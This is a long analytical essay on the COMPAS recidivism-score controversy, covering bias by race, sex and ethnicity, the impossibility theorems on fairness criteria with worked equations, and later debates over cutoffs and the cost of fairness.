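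ProPublica conceded that four of the 10,985 defendants in its survival analysis of violence scores had overlapping time intervals. It regretted the error but said that fixing it did not change the results. ProPublica also accepted that it had used different samples for different analyses and that accuracy was lower in the survival sample, but it called this criticism "correct but misleading" because it had used the most complete data that each method allowed.

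Northpointe's successor company, equivant, has maintained Northpointe's position. Its *Response to ProPublica* states that Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a teaching case from the City University of New York, lists among its readings a further defence that the company published in 2024.

### Women and Hispanic defendants

If a fair score must mean the same risk for everyone, COMPAS is unfair to women. ProPublica found that women in the high band reoffended less often than men (47.5% against 61.2%), so a high score overstates a woman's risk relative to a man's. This gap is far larger than any racial gap in the general score. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a data science notebook, points out that readers can check the difference between women and men with simpler methods than ProPublica's survival estimates.

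In the regression that Flores and colleagues used to clear COMPAS of racial bias, a woman's odds of rearrest were only 0.61 times those of a man of the same age and decile score. They did not discuss this difference, which was statistically significant. By the standard they applied to race, it means the score is biased by sex. A man with a 61% chance of rearrest, for example, has odds of 1.56. Multiplying by 0.61 gives 0.95, or a 49% chance for a comparable woman, close to what ProPublica found.

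A 2016 study found the same problem in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool that federal probation officers use. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, the tool predicted arrests well for both sexes but overestimated women's risk. Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the three researchers who defended COMPAS, co-wrote the study. Northpointe could reply that Broward chose not to use the separate version of COMPAS for women. That would shift some of the responsibility to the county, but Northpointe would also be conceding that the score used there did not mean the same risk for everyone.

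The evidence on Hispanic defendants is less clear. Hamilton (2019), in *The Biased Algorithm*, compared them with everyone else in ProPublica's data. Among those with high scores, 57% of Hispanic defendants reoffended, against 75% of the others. Hispanic defendants with high scores reoffended barely more often than those with medium scores, and the AUC was significantly lower for Hispanic defendants than for the others.

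Hamilton also ran the intercept and slope tests. On the general scale, the odds of reoffending rose less with each additional decile for Hispanic defendants than for others (p = 0.015). On the violence scale, Hispanic defendants reoffended less often than others with the same score (p = 0.04). Both results changed little when she controlled for age, sex and prior offences. Hamilton therefore found bias by ethnicity using the same method that had shown no racial bias between Black and white defendants.

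These results are based on few people, however. Only 509 of the 6,172 defendants in the general sample are Hispanic, and Hamilton's percentages imply that fewer than 50 of them had a high score. The numbers are smaller still for violence. The recorded rate for Hispanic defendants falls to zero at decile 7, rises at 8 and 9, and returns to zero at 10, probably because there are only a handful of cases at each score. ProPublica's survival model, which covers more people, showed no significant difference between Hispanic and white defendants in how much a high score raised the risk.

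Hamilton argues that COMPAS performs worse for Hispanic defendants on both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, so there is no need to choose between them. It does perform worse on Northpointe's measure. For ProPublica's, she uses the share of reoffenders whom the score identified, which at a cutoff of 8 was only 14% for Hispanic defendants, less than half the share for others. But a reoffender whom the tool misses has received a lenient label, and ProPublica had treated that error as an advantage for white defendants. Hamilton's results also show that the tool was modestly better at recognising non-reoffenders among Hispanic defendants than among others, and non-reoffenders were the people ProPublica was most concerned about. The 14% figure shows that the score is less accurate for Hispanic defendants, not that it is harsher on them.

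### Which question, and whose

Northpointe's measure helps a judge decide how far to trust a high-risk label, while ProPublica's measure gives the chance that a defendant who will not reoffend is labeled high risk anyway.

But the sheriff's office that buys the tool and the county officials who decide what follows from a score of 5 or 8 are practitioners too. They set rules for thousands of people at once and can look up what happened to earlier defendants. It is useful for them to know what share of harmless people a rule would label dangerous, and how that share compares between Black and white residents.

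## The proofs that the two standards conflict

Two papers from the autumn of 2016 proved that a risk label can almost never both mean the same risk for both races and fall equally often on people of each race who do not reoffend, though a county might reasonably want both. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) deals with scores that estimate a probability. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), first posted in October 2016, deals with a yes-or-no label such as "higher risk". Northpointe had already argued that an unbiased score would produce unequal error rates when groups differ, and the proofs gave that argument a mathematical basis.

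### One equation from four cells

Chouldechova's proof needs only the four cells of a table like ProPublica's. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN reoffend and (1 − p)N do not.

1. The label catches a share (1 − FNR) of the reoffenders, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct higher-risk labels.
2. Among people with the label, a share PPV (the positive predictive value) reoffend and a share 1 − PPV do not. For every correct label there are therefore (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones.
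3. Multiplying the two gives the number of non-reoffenders with the label. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of all non-reoffenders, gives the false positive rate, FPR.

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for any such table, and ProPublica's counts for Broward fit it.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate, p | 0.514 | 0.394 |
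| p ÷ (1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product: false positive rate | 45% | 23% |

Suppose that the label had met Northpointe's standard exactly, with a PPV of 0.6 for both groups, and had also missed 40% of the reoffenders in each. The product of the last two factors would be 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4 for both groups. The base rates alone would then make the false positive rates differ, at 0.4 × 1.059, or 42%, for Black defendants and 0.4 × 0.649, or 26%, for white defendants.

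If the false positive rate is instead fixed at 30% for both groups and the PPV stays at 0.6, the equation implies that the label misses 58% of Black reoffenders but only 31% of white reoffenders. So by the theorem, at least one of the two error rates must differ between the groups, but it can be either one. Leaving aside useless labels, the only exception is a label that is never wrong about the people it marks as higher risk. The middle factor is then zero, so the false positive rate is zero for both groups, whatever their base rates.

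### Two lines that meet at perfect prediction

Kleinberg and colleagues set three conditions for a score between 0 and 1. The first is strict calibration, which means that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for reoffenders. The last two extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores without a cutoff. To apply the theorem to COMPAS deciles, which are not probabilities, one can replace each decile with the share of people in it who reoffended.

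The proof is short.

1. Take everyone in one group with the same score, say 50 people at 0.3. By calibration, 15 of them reoffend. Their scores also add up to 50 × 0.3 = 15.
2. The same match holds at every score, so all the scores in the group add up to its number of reoffenders. Its average score is therefore its base rate, p.
3. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders. The group's average is a mix of the two, so (1 − p)x + py = p.
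4. Rearranging gives x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y), which is a straight line for each group.
5. The other two conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. With the Broward base rates, x must equal 1.059 × (1 − y) and also 0.649 × (1 − y). That is possible only if 1 − y is zero, so y = 1 and x = 0.

If the average score is 0 among non-reoffenders and 1 among reoffenders, then every non-reoffender scored 0 and every reoffender scored 1, so the score would have to predict perfectly. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conflict disappears. Even then, an informative score may not meet all three conditions, although giving everyone the same score always does.

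In *Beyond Incompatibility*, Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) point out that the proof doesn't require full calibration. It only requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, so a score could be badly miscalibrated at every level and still be subject to the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists other incompatibility results, including a proof that any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible. Some looser criteria avoid the problem. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) define one that every calibrated score meets and that is compatible with equal error rates.

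Neither proof depends on how the scores are produced. The decisions of a judge who sorts defendants by instinct fall into the same four cells as those of software, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that their result applies to human decision-makers. The imbalance is harder to find in a judge's record, because nobody can observe what the people he detained would have done if released. The problem also arises outside criminal justice. If more women than men carry a disease, a test that estimates the risk of carrying it must either give skewed estimates for at least one sex or score the healthy people or the carriers of one sex higher on average than those of the other.

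### How much of the gap was unavoidable

Chouldechova calls the error rates that ProPublica reported "a direct consequence" of predictive parity and different base rates. These two conditions explain why there is a gap, but not its size. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. By her equation, this ratio is the product of 1.63 from the base rates, 0.85 from the positive predictive values and 1.38 from the shares of reoffenders that COMPAS flagged. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups and nothing else had changed, the ratio would have been 1.39. The factors are not fully separate, though, because a single cutoff will also flag a larger share of the reoffenders in a group with higher scores.

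Real scores never meet the three conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version with a tolerance, ε. If all three hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or reoffenders in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

At a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105, less than the 0.12 difference between the Broward base rates. A score that met all three conditions there to within 1% would therefore have to give reoffenders an average of nearly 0.9. At a tolerance of 5%, f is 0.32, so the theorem rules out nothing in Broward and is too loose to show whether a decent compromise was possible there.

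Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replaced this bound with an exact sum. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. Then:

(gap in average score between people with the same outcome) + (gap in reoffending between people with the same score) = (mean squared error) × (difference in group shares)

The first gap measures how far a score departs from ProPublica's kind of standard, and the second measures how far it departs from Northpointe's. Both are weighted sums that give the most weight to scores or outcomes that are common and in which both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for reoffending and 0 for not reoffending. The last term is one group's share of the reoffenders minus its share of the non-reoffenders. Elzayn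 and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The 2016 theorem follows, because if both gaps are zero, the right-hand side must also be zero, which requires either a perfect score or equal base rates.

For the Broward labels, the sum can be calculated by treating the label as a score with two values, 0.62 for higher risk and 0.32 for low risk. These are the shares of defendants with each label, Black and white combined, who reoffended. The mean squared error of this score is 0.226. Black defendants make up 66.3% of the reoffenders and 54.7% of the non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.116. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a sum of about 0.026. Unequal error rates account for 56% of it, and the other 44% arises because Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label. On this scale the labels broke Northpointe's standard almost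 as much as ProPublica's, although the weights are statistical and do not measure how much each failure matters to anyone.

At the same accuracy, closing one gap enlarges the other by the same amount. If the base rates don't change, only a more accurate score reduces the total of the two gaps. The COMPAS labels had not reduced it much, since giving every defendant the same score would have produced a mean squared error of 0.249, only a tenth higher than that of the labels. When Elzayn and Goldin trained their own models on the Broward data, the total fell as they added inputs and accuracy improved. Methods designed to make predictions fairer mostly narrowed one gap while widening the other, and when they reduced accuracy they also raised the total. The total has a weakness as a measure, because gaps in opposite directions cancel and it can be small even when both gaps are large.

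These proofs do not show that either standard is better. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

The base rate p in the proofs is also only the share of defendants recorded as reoffending, and the Broward records measure charges rather than behaviour. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, object that equalising error rates against such records only makes a tool equally good at predicting policing. If Black and white defendants actually offended at the same rate and only the records differed, the theorem would not force the two standards to conflict when measured against actual behaviour.

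### Meeting several standards in part

Calibrated scores can have equal error rates at a cutoff if they give up predictive parity at that cutoff. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) constructs such a case. A separate, invented example with 80 people in each group shows how this works.

| | Score | People | Reoffended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 0.75 | 40 | 30 |
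| | 0.25 | 40 | 10 |
| Group B | 0.50 | 30 | 15 |
| | 0.10 | 50 | 5 |

In this example, every score matches the share of people with that score who reoffended, in both groups. With a cutoff of 0.4, 25% of the non-reoffenders in each group are labelled high-risk and 25% of the reoffenders are not. Of the people labelled high-risk, 75% in group A reoffended, against 50% in group B. A judge can see this difference from the scores, but one who sees only the label will overestimate the risk of the labelled people in group B or underestimate it in group A. Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar worked out when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates in this way. Their solution would be of little help to a court that receives "high", "medium" or "low" and acts on that label.

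Zehlike and colleagues propose a compromise for the scores themselves. They draw on law, where courts usually balance conflicting rights rather than satisfy one completely. Their method, FAIM, first makes three versions of the scores. The first calibrates each person's score by replacing it with the reoffending rate among people in the same group with that score. The second adjusts both groups' scores so that their non-reoffenders have the same distribution of scores, and the third does the same for reoffenders. FAIM then blends the three versions using optimal transport, a mathematical way of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. The user chooses how much weight each version gets.

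When Zehlike and colleagues applied FAIM to the Broward file, using each of its three versions alone and an equal mix of them, almost the only labels that changed were those of people with a score of 5, just above the cutoff. The clearest effect came from calibration by sex, which moved women with a 5, but not men, into the low-risk group. The label was then right for 61% of these women, up from 39%, which fits the earlier evidence that COMPAS overstates women's risk.

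Zehlike and colleagues concluded that it would be better to abandon COMPAS, since it is "futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing". "Random guessing" is a fair description of the labels at a score of 5, which were right 47% of the time, but they acknowledge that even a calibrated score would be right little more than half the time near the cutoff. Across the whole dataset, the labels were right for 65% of people. They also expected accuracy of at least 90% in deciles 1 and 10, which wrongly treats a decile as a probability. Their detailed results group people only by sex, so the experiment does not show how far a compromise could narrow the racial gaps.

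According to Zehlike and colleagues, Geoff Pleiss and others found in 2017 that a calibrated score can equalise only one of the two error rates, in a relaxed form, and that doing so amounts to randomising some predictions. They advised practitioners to choose the criterion that matters most rather than compromise between criteria. In 2023, however, Andrew Bell and others found that tolerating small violations can make it possible to meet several criteria at once.

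The two standards can also be reconciled if the base rates change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same regardless of the rule, and shows that a rule can then satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates. By Chouldechova's equation, an imperfect rule can do this only if it makes the two groups' base rates equal. The argument therefore depends on defendants knowing the rule and adjusting their behavior to it, which is hard to imagine when the score's formula is secret.

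### Changing what follows from the score

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks this search for the right criterion is misguided. He considers a perfect risk score, which would satisfy every condition in the 2016 theorem. In Broward, it would label 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants as higher risk. If the label led to jail, the county would detain Black defendants at a higher rate and could call the result fair. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, so he thinks the score would punish Black communities for conditions others imposed on them.

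He therefore recommends reforms before and after the decision. Before it, governments can reduce the difference in risk by improving access to education, welfare and housing, all of which he cites as reducing crime. They can also stop criminalising conduct that the law once targeted to control minorities. These reforms would bring base rates closer together, and without perfect prediction, only equal base rates would remove the conflict. After the decision, courts can make a high score less damaging. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in recidivism. Courts can also respond to high risk with practical support.

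A formula in Chouldechova's paper shows how much this second kind of reform could achieve. If a higher-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white non-reoffenders is that penalty times the difference in their false positive rates. With the Broward rates, a label that adds 60 days in jail leads to about 13 more days on average for Black non-reoffenders than for white ones. If the label adds 10 days, the difference is about two days. Chouldechova notes that some agencies intend the label to bring help, in which case the same unequal error rates can favour the group with more false positives.

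Green's proposals offer less of an escape from the theorem than the paper's title suggests. The equation still holds wherever the base rates differ, and smaller penalties only reduce the harm of violating one of the standards. Better schools will not help a judge who has to decide now whom to release. But Green is right that the theorem treats the penalty and the social conditions as fixed, and a county controls at least the penalty.

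### Which standard is about fairness

In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. If he is right, a score can violate that standard without wronging anyone, and the conflict between the two standards poses no dilemma. For example, if Broward had scored 500 more white people, all of whom received low scores and did not reoffend, the white false positive rate would have fallen from 23% to 18%. The racial gap would have grown even though no other defendant's score had changed.

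The legal scholar Deborah Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group, and regards a difference as possible evidence of unfairness, not as proof. In Broward the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the labels erred towards caution for Black defendants and towards leniency for white defendants. Hellman's view seems right for this case, because everyone faced the same cutoff and the different ratios could come from the different spread of scores in each group.

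Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people who each receive a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The obvious way to predict whose coin will land heads is to use the printed number as the score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. This method does not use the room a person is in, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

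In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, each room has 10 heads among 20 people. The results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
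| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share with a prediction of heads | 60% | 50% |

The method violates error rate balance, predictive parity and statistical parity, even though the base rates are equal and the 2016 theorems therefore do not imply a conflict. The violations arise because Room B has more people whose coins are close to even. Since nobody is treated unfairly because of their room, Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. Of the eleven criteria he examines, he rules out all except calibration, which the method cannot violate.

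The argument undermines ProPublica's step from unequal error rates to the word "biased" in its headline. It also undermines Northpointe's use of predictive parity, since the positive predictive values differ between the rooms too. It does not show that COMPAS is fair. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, affects both how people behave and what their records contain, and that unequal error rates can be evidence that a score relies on race or a stand-in for it. He also separates predictions from decisions, so a fair score can still be part of an unfair practice. Much like Green, he advises that it may be better to change social conditions, or what officials do with a score, than to change the score.

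In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They hold that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The number on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas a COMPAS score rests on what happened to other people who gave similar answers. Unlike a coin's owner, a defendant can therefore object to being judged by other people's conduct. Hedden needs only one case in which a fair method breaks a criterion to show that the criterion is not necessary for every prediction. The criterion might still be necessary for predictions about people from data on other people.

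A score that gave every Black defendant 0.51 and every white defendant 0.39 would be perfectly calibrated by race, but few people would call it fair. Hedden raises a similar problem. If the coins had no labels and one knew only that coins in one room land heads 10% of the time and coins in the other 30%, the only calibrated method would judge people by their room. He grants that this may be a real dilemma, but if one principle has to go, he would rather drop the rule against using group membership than drop calibration.

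People also belong to more than one group. In Broward, the same COMPAS score meant nearly the same risk of recorded reoffending for Black and white defendants, but not for men and women. Even a score calibrated separately by race and by sex could overstate or understate the risk for Black women. So a judge who knows that a score is calibrated by race still cannot assume that it means the same risk for any two defendants. Calibrating it for every possible group would again require perfect prediction.

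*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects calibration as a necessary condition for fairness by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. People do not generally think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it is not calibrated across groups, and the chapter finds no reason to hold software to a stricter rule. Its argument therefore permits adjusting scores afterwards to reduce a gap in false positive rates. The comparison is weaker for a risk score than for an interview, because the score's whole purpose is to show an official how likely an outcome is.

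Darapaneni and colleagues would choose the fairness standard according to how the score is used. Where a positive result only leads to further review, they suggest that equal false negative rates may matter most. For detention they favour equal false positive rates, because each false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. They consider calibration most important when a professional reads the score and applies a single threshold. Broward's officials used COMPAS both to inform release hearings and to set how often released defendants had to report. On this view, the same score could need a different standard for each use.

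## One threshold or two: the argument over the cost of fairness

A county that wants to detain Black and white defendants at equal rates, or to wrongly detain harmless defendants of each race at equal rates, can set a separate score cutoff for each race. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated that this would increase violent crime in Broward by 4 to 9%, depending on the fairness standard. A reply from 2025 argues that such estimates are too high because they rely on biased arrest records.

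### A price on detention

Let r be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining the defendant prevents r violent crimes on average, so the net benefit is r − c. This is positive when r is above c and negative when r is below c, so the best rule is a single cutoff at c for defendants of every race.

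*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) expresses c as the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. Data cannot settle what this ratio should be. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the court should detain anyone with a risk of at least 50%. If it is worth ten times the cost, the cutoff drops to 10%.

If the court must detain the same share of each race, it does best by detaining the riskiest people in each group until it reaches that share. For example, to detain 30% of each group, it might need a risk cutoff of 0.2 for Black defendants and 0.1 for white defendants.

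Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to one cutoff per group, but the proof needs another step. Suppose a rule detains four people with a 10% risk and releases nine people of the same race with a 60% risk. On average, 3.6 of the four would have committed no crime. If the court swaps the two sets, it detains nine people, of whom 3.6 would again have committed no crime (9 × 0.4). The false positive rate stays the same, but the court prevents 5.4 crimes instead of 0.4. It also detains five more people, at a cost of 5c, which is less than the benefit of preventing five more crimes because c is below 1. Any rule that releases riskier people while detaining safer ones of the same race allows a swap like this, so the best rule has a cutoff in each group, and the two cutoffs would be the same only by chance.

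### The estimate for Broward

Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied violent reoffending within two years among 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Broward file. They estimated risk with a logistic regression trained on all the available information about each defendant except race. They used this instead of COMPAS because a ten-point scale is coarse and Northpointe had not fitted it to Broward. The regression ranked new defendants slightly better than the COMPAS violence score, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73, and adding race did not improve it.

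Every rule in the comparison had to detain 30% of defendants, which is the share with a COMPAS violence score of 5 or more. Otherwise a rule could look safer simply by locking up more people. The researchers split the data at random 100 times, each time fitting the model and the cutoffs on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest. These are the averages, compared with a single cutoff:

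| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a single cutoff would release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The increases are relative. If 100 people released under a single cutoff were later arrested for violence, the number under equal detention rates would be about 109.

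The single cutoff, however, detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who would not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. These gaps arise partly because Black defendants in Broward more often have prior arrests, which strongly predict new ones.

To bring both detention rates to 30%, the court would release 10 more of every 100 Black defendants and detain 12 more of every 100 white defendants. The newly detained white defendants would all have lower estimated risks than anyone detained under the single cutoff, and the newly released Black defendants would all have higher estimated risks than anyone released under it.

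Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most violent crime is between people who know each other, so the Black communities that might benefit from this exchange would also suffer most of the added violence. If the costs and benefits are about the same for everyone, the single cutoff is the best rule for each community on its own. Assuming they are the same is a strong assumption for a community in which many people are already in jail.

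All of these rules are hypothetical. Broward did not detain everyone with a score of 5 or more, and the trade-offs would be different in a county that detained 10% of defendants.

Standards closer to Northpointe's can also require two cutoffs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar exercise with ProPublica's data, in which equal positive predictive values needed only slightly different cutoffs for white defendants and everyone else. But when the constraint was instead an equal reoffending rate among released defendants in both groups, the best rule released every white defendant with an estimated risk below 98%.

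In other settings, equality between groups may not require a trade-off. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a programme that uses a risk score to decide whom to offer help. Using a separate cutoff for each racial and ethnic group could equalise the share of at-risk people identified in each, without making the model's selections less precise overall.

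### Why one cutoff gives unequal error rates

A cutoff determines how the court treats a person at the margin, whose risk is just high enough for detention, while a false positive rate depends on everyone above and below the cutoff. Economists who study discrimination call the confusion between the two the problem of *infra-marginality*.

Hedden's two rooms, for example, had the same base rate and cutoff, but the false positive rate was 30% in room A and 40% in room B. If the numbers on the coins were risks of reoffending, a court could narrow that gap only by releasing people in room B with a 60% risk or detaining people in room A with a 12.5% risk.

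Corbett-Davies and colleagues made the same point with two simulated populations of equal average risk. Even if the social reforms Green recommends equalized base rates, a single cutoff could still produce unequal error rates.

Better predictions would also help. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) treats departures from a single standard as a form of discrimination and proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart from it less. Raising the cutoff for everyone would reduce needless detentions in each group, but the court would release more people who go on to offend.

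### When two cutoffs are the same standard

The argument for a single cutoff is for a single level of risk, which can correspond to different scores for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with a 7 reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. To hold both to the same standard, a court that detained men with scores of 5 or higher would therefore have to detain only women with scores of 7 or higher.

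*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a general version of this rule. The best cutoff for each group depends on what a score means in that group and how harmful each possible mistake is, not on how many people in the group have high or low scores.

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise the possibility, which they take from the legal scholar Aziz Huq, that detaining a Black defendant does more social harm than detaining a white defendant. If so, c is higher for Black defendants, and the best rule has two cutoffs even without a fairness requirement. I think this is a better argument for separate cutoffs than the goal of equal error rates, because it identifies a harm that the cutoffs would reduce.

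American law makes either argument hard to act on. With a separate cutoff for each race, a court could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that judges would apply strict scrutiny to such a policy, the most demanding test under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes the same problem as a conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals.

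### A calibrated score that discriminates

A single cutoff does not guarantee fair treatment either, even when the score is calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In his county, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and the cutoff is 30%. He uses prior arrests and other information to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. He ignores this information for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%.

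The score is calibrated, since 20% of the people with a score of 20% reoffend, whether they are Black or white. But the court detains the Black defendants with a score of 40% and no white defendants, although some of the white defendants are just as risky. An auditor with only the scores and outcomes could not tell whether the official hid information or never had it.

Banks once did something similar through *redlining*. They judged applicants by neighbourhood and ignored their individual finances, which let them refuse loans to creditworthy people in poor, largely minority areas. The imagined official also ignores information about a group, but he does so to favour the group rather than exclude it.

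Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had designed a risk score this way. But carelessness could have the same effect, and their own model slightly outperformed COMPAS, which suggests that COMPAS did not use some useful information. They concluded that checking a score for discrimination requires looking at the algorithm itself, so Northpointe's matching reoffending rates are not enough.

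### The reply: race, scores and amplification

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, and Warut Khern-am-nuai, who studies information systems at McGill, dispute the idea that fairness leads to more crime. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2025), they first argue that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that ordinary prediction models make the disparity worse.

They compared Black people with everyone else in 60,789 rows of COMPAS scores that ProPublica had released, using three methods. The first gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their group, so that the two groups become similar on average. The second pairs each Black person with a similar person of another race. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into sets of similar people and compares scores within each set. Depending on the method, Black people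 had scores 12 to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. For Hispanic people, the difference was 5 to 9%.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables includes no prior offences or arrests. It covers age, sex, language, marital status, legal and custody status, and a few administrative details. Criminal history is central to the COMPAS formula, so leaving it out is a serious problem for a causal claim.

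A simpler objection is that COMPAS does not use race, so two people with the same inputs get the same score. Any racial difference in a comparison must therefore come from inputs that the comparison did not hold equal. Using the same methods, the study also found that married people scored 31 to 33% lower than similar unmarried people, although marital status is not among the seven inputs that Northpointe listed in 2016. The racial gap may still be unjust, because discrimination can affect a person's record or employment. The study does not separate those effects of discrimination from a direct effect of race.

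Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also found that a model trained on the COMPAS data amplified its bias. They divided the scores into high and low risk and found that Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label. When they trained a logistic regression on the data, the ratio in its predictions was 2.66. The inverse ratio, the other group's rate divided by the Black rate, fell from 0.48 to 0.38. They concluded that 79% of the bias in the output came from the dataset and 21% from the model.

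The split is miscalculated. The gap between the ratio and 1, which would mean equality, grew from 0.518 to 0.625. That increase is 21% of the starting gap but only 17% of the final gap.

A larger problem is that they call the Broward file COMPAS's training data. Northpointe did not build COMPAS on this file, which contains the scores COMPAS gave people in Broward. The "bias in the dataset" is therefore the racial gap in COMPAS's own labels, and the "bias from the model" is what their regression added in copying those labels. Because the regression imitated COMPAS using limited information, its wider racial gap cannot show that COMPAS itself widened a gap in the data Northpointe used to build it.

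Copying can widen a gap. Suppose 60% of one type of person and 40% of another have the high-risk label, and the model cannot distinguish people within each type. If it picks the more common label for each type, it will call everyone of the first type high risk and nobody of the second.

ProPublica's counts allow a better test of whether COMPAS amplifies disparities. Black defendants were 1.3 times as likely as white defendants to have a recorded new offence, but 1.7 times as likely to be labelled higher risk, or about 2.5 times as likely with a cutoff of 8. So the labels exaggerated the recorded difference. Since Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, most of the exaggeration probably comes from turning a ten-point score into a yes-or-no label. A county can reduce this problem by considering the full score.

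### What the fairness constraints changed

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai next searched for models that met a fairness constraint. In the first search, they required that equal shares of Black people and others receive a low-risk label. Compared with the most accurate model, the one that came closest to meeting this constraint had 31% lower accuracy for Black people and 4.5% lower accuracy for everyone else.

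They then used data on actual reoffending to count the mistakes, and repeated the exercise with equalized odds, which requires equal error rates. Their tables treat low risk as the "positive" result, so a false positive there is a reoffender with a low-risk label. In plainer terms, the counts for 621 Black people and 623 others are:

| | Equal labels: before | Equal labels: after | Equalized odds: before | Equalized odds: after |
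| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people labelled high risk | 218 | 14 | 296 | 156 |
| Others labelled high risk | 82 | 9 | 135 | 63 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |

The first constrained model achieved equality by labelling almost nobody high risk. It was right for 66% of people, while labelling everyone low risk would have been right for 65%. In the 2017 study, every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, so the added crime came from changing which people the court detained. In this model, the constraint was introduced and high-risk labels nearly disappeared at the same time, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated using the counts.

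Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the results for equalized odds as equivalent, but these results support their argument much better. The number of correct labels fell only from 952 to 944 out of 1,244. The model labelled 102 fewer non-reoffenders high risk but missed 110 more reoffenders, so the two changes almost cancelled out. The model still did not equalise the error rates in these counts. Among people who did not reoffend, it labelled 7.5% of Black people and 2.7% of others high risk.

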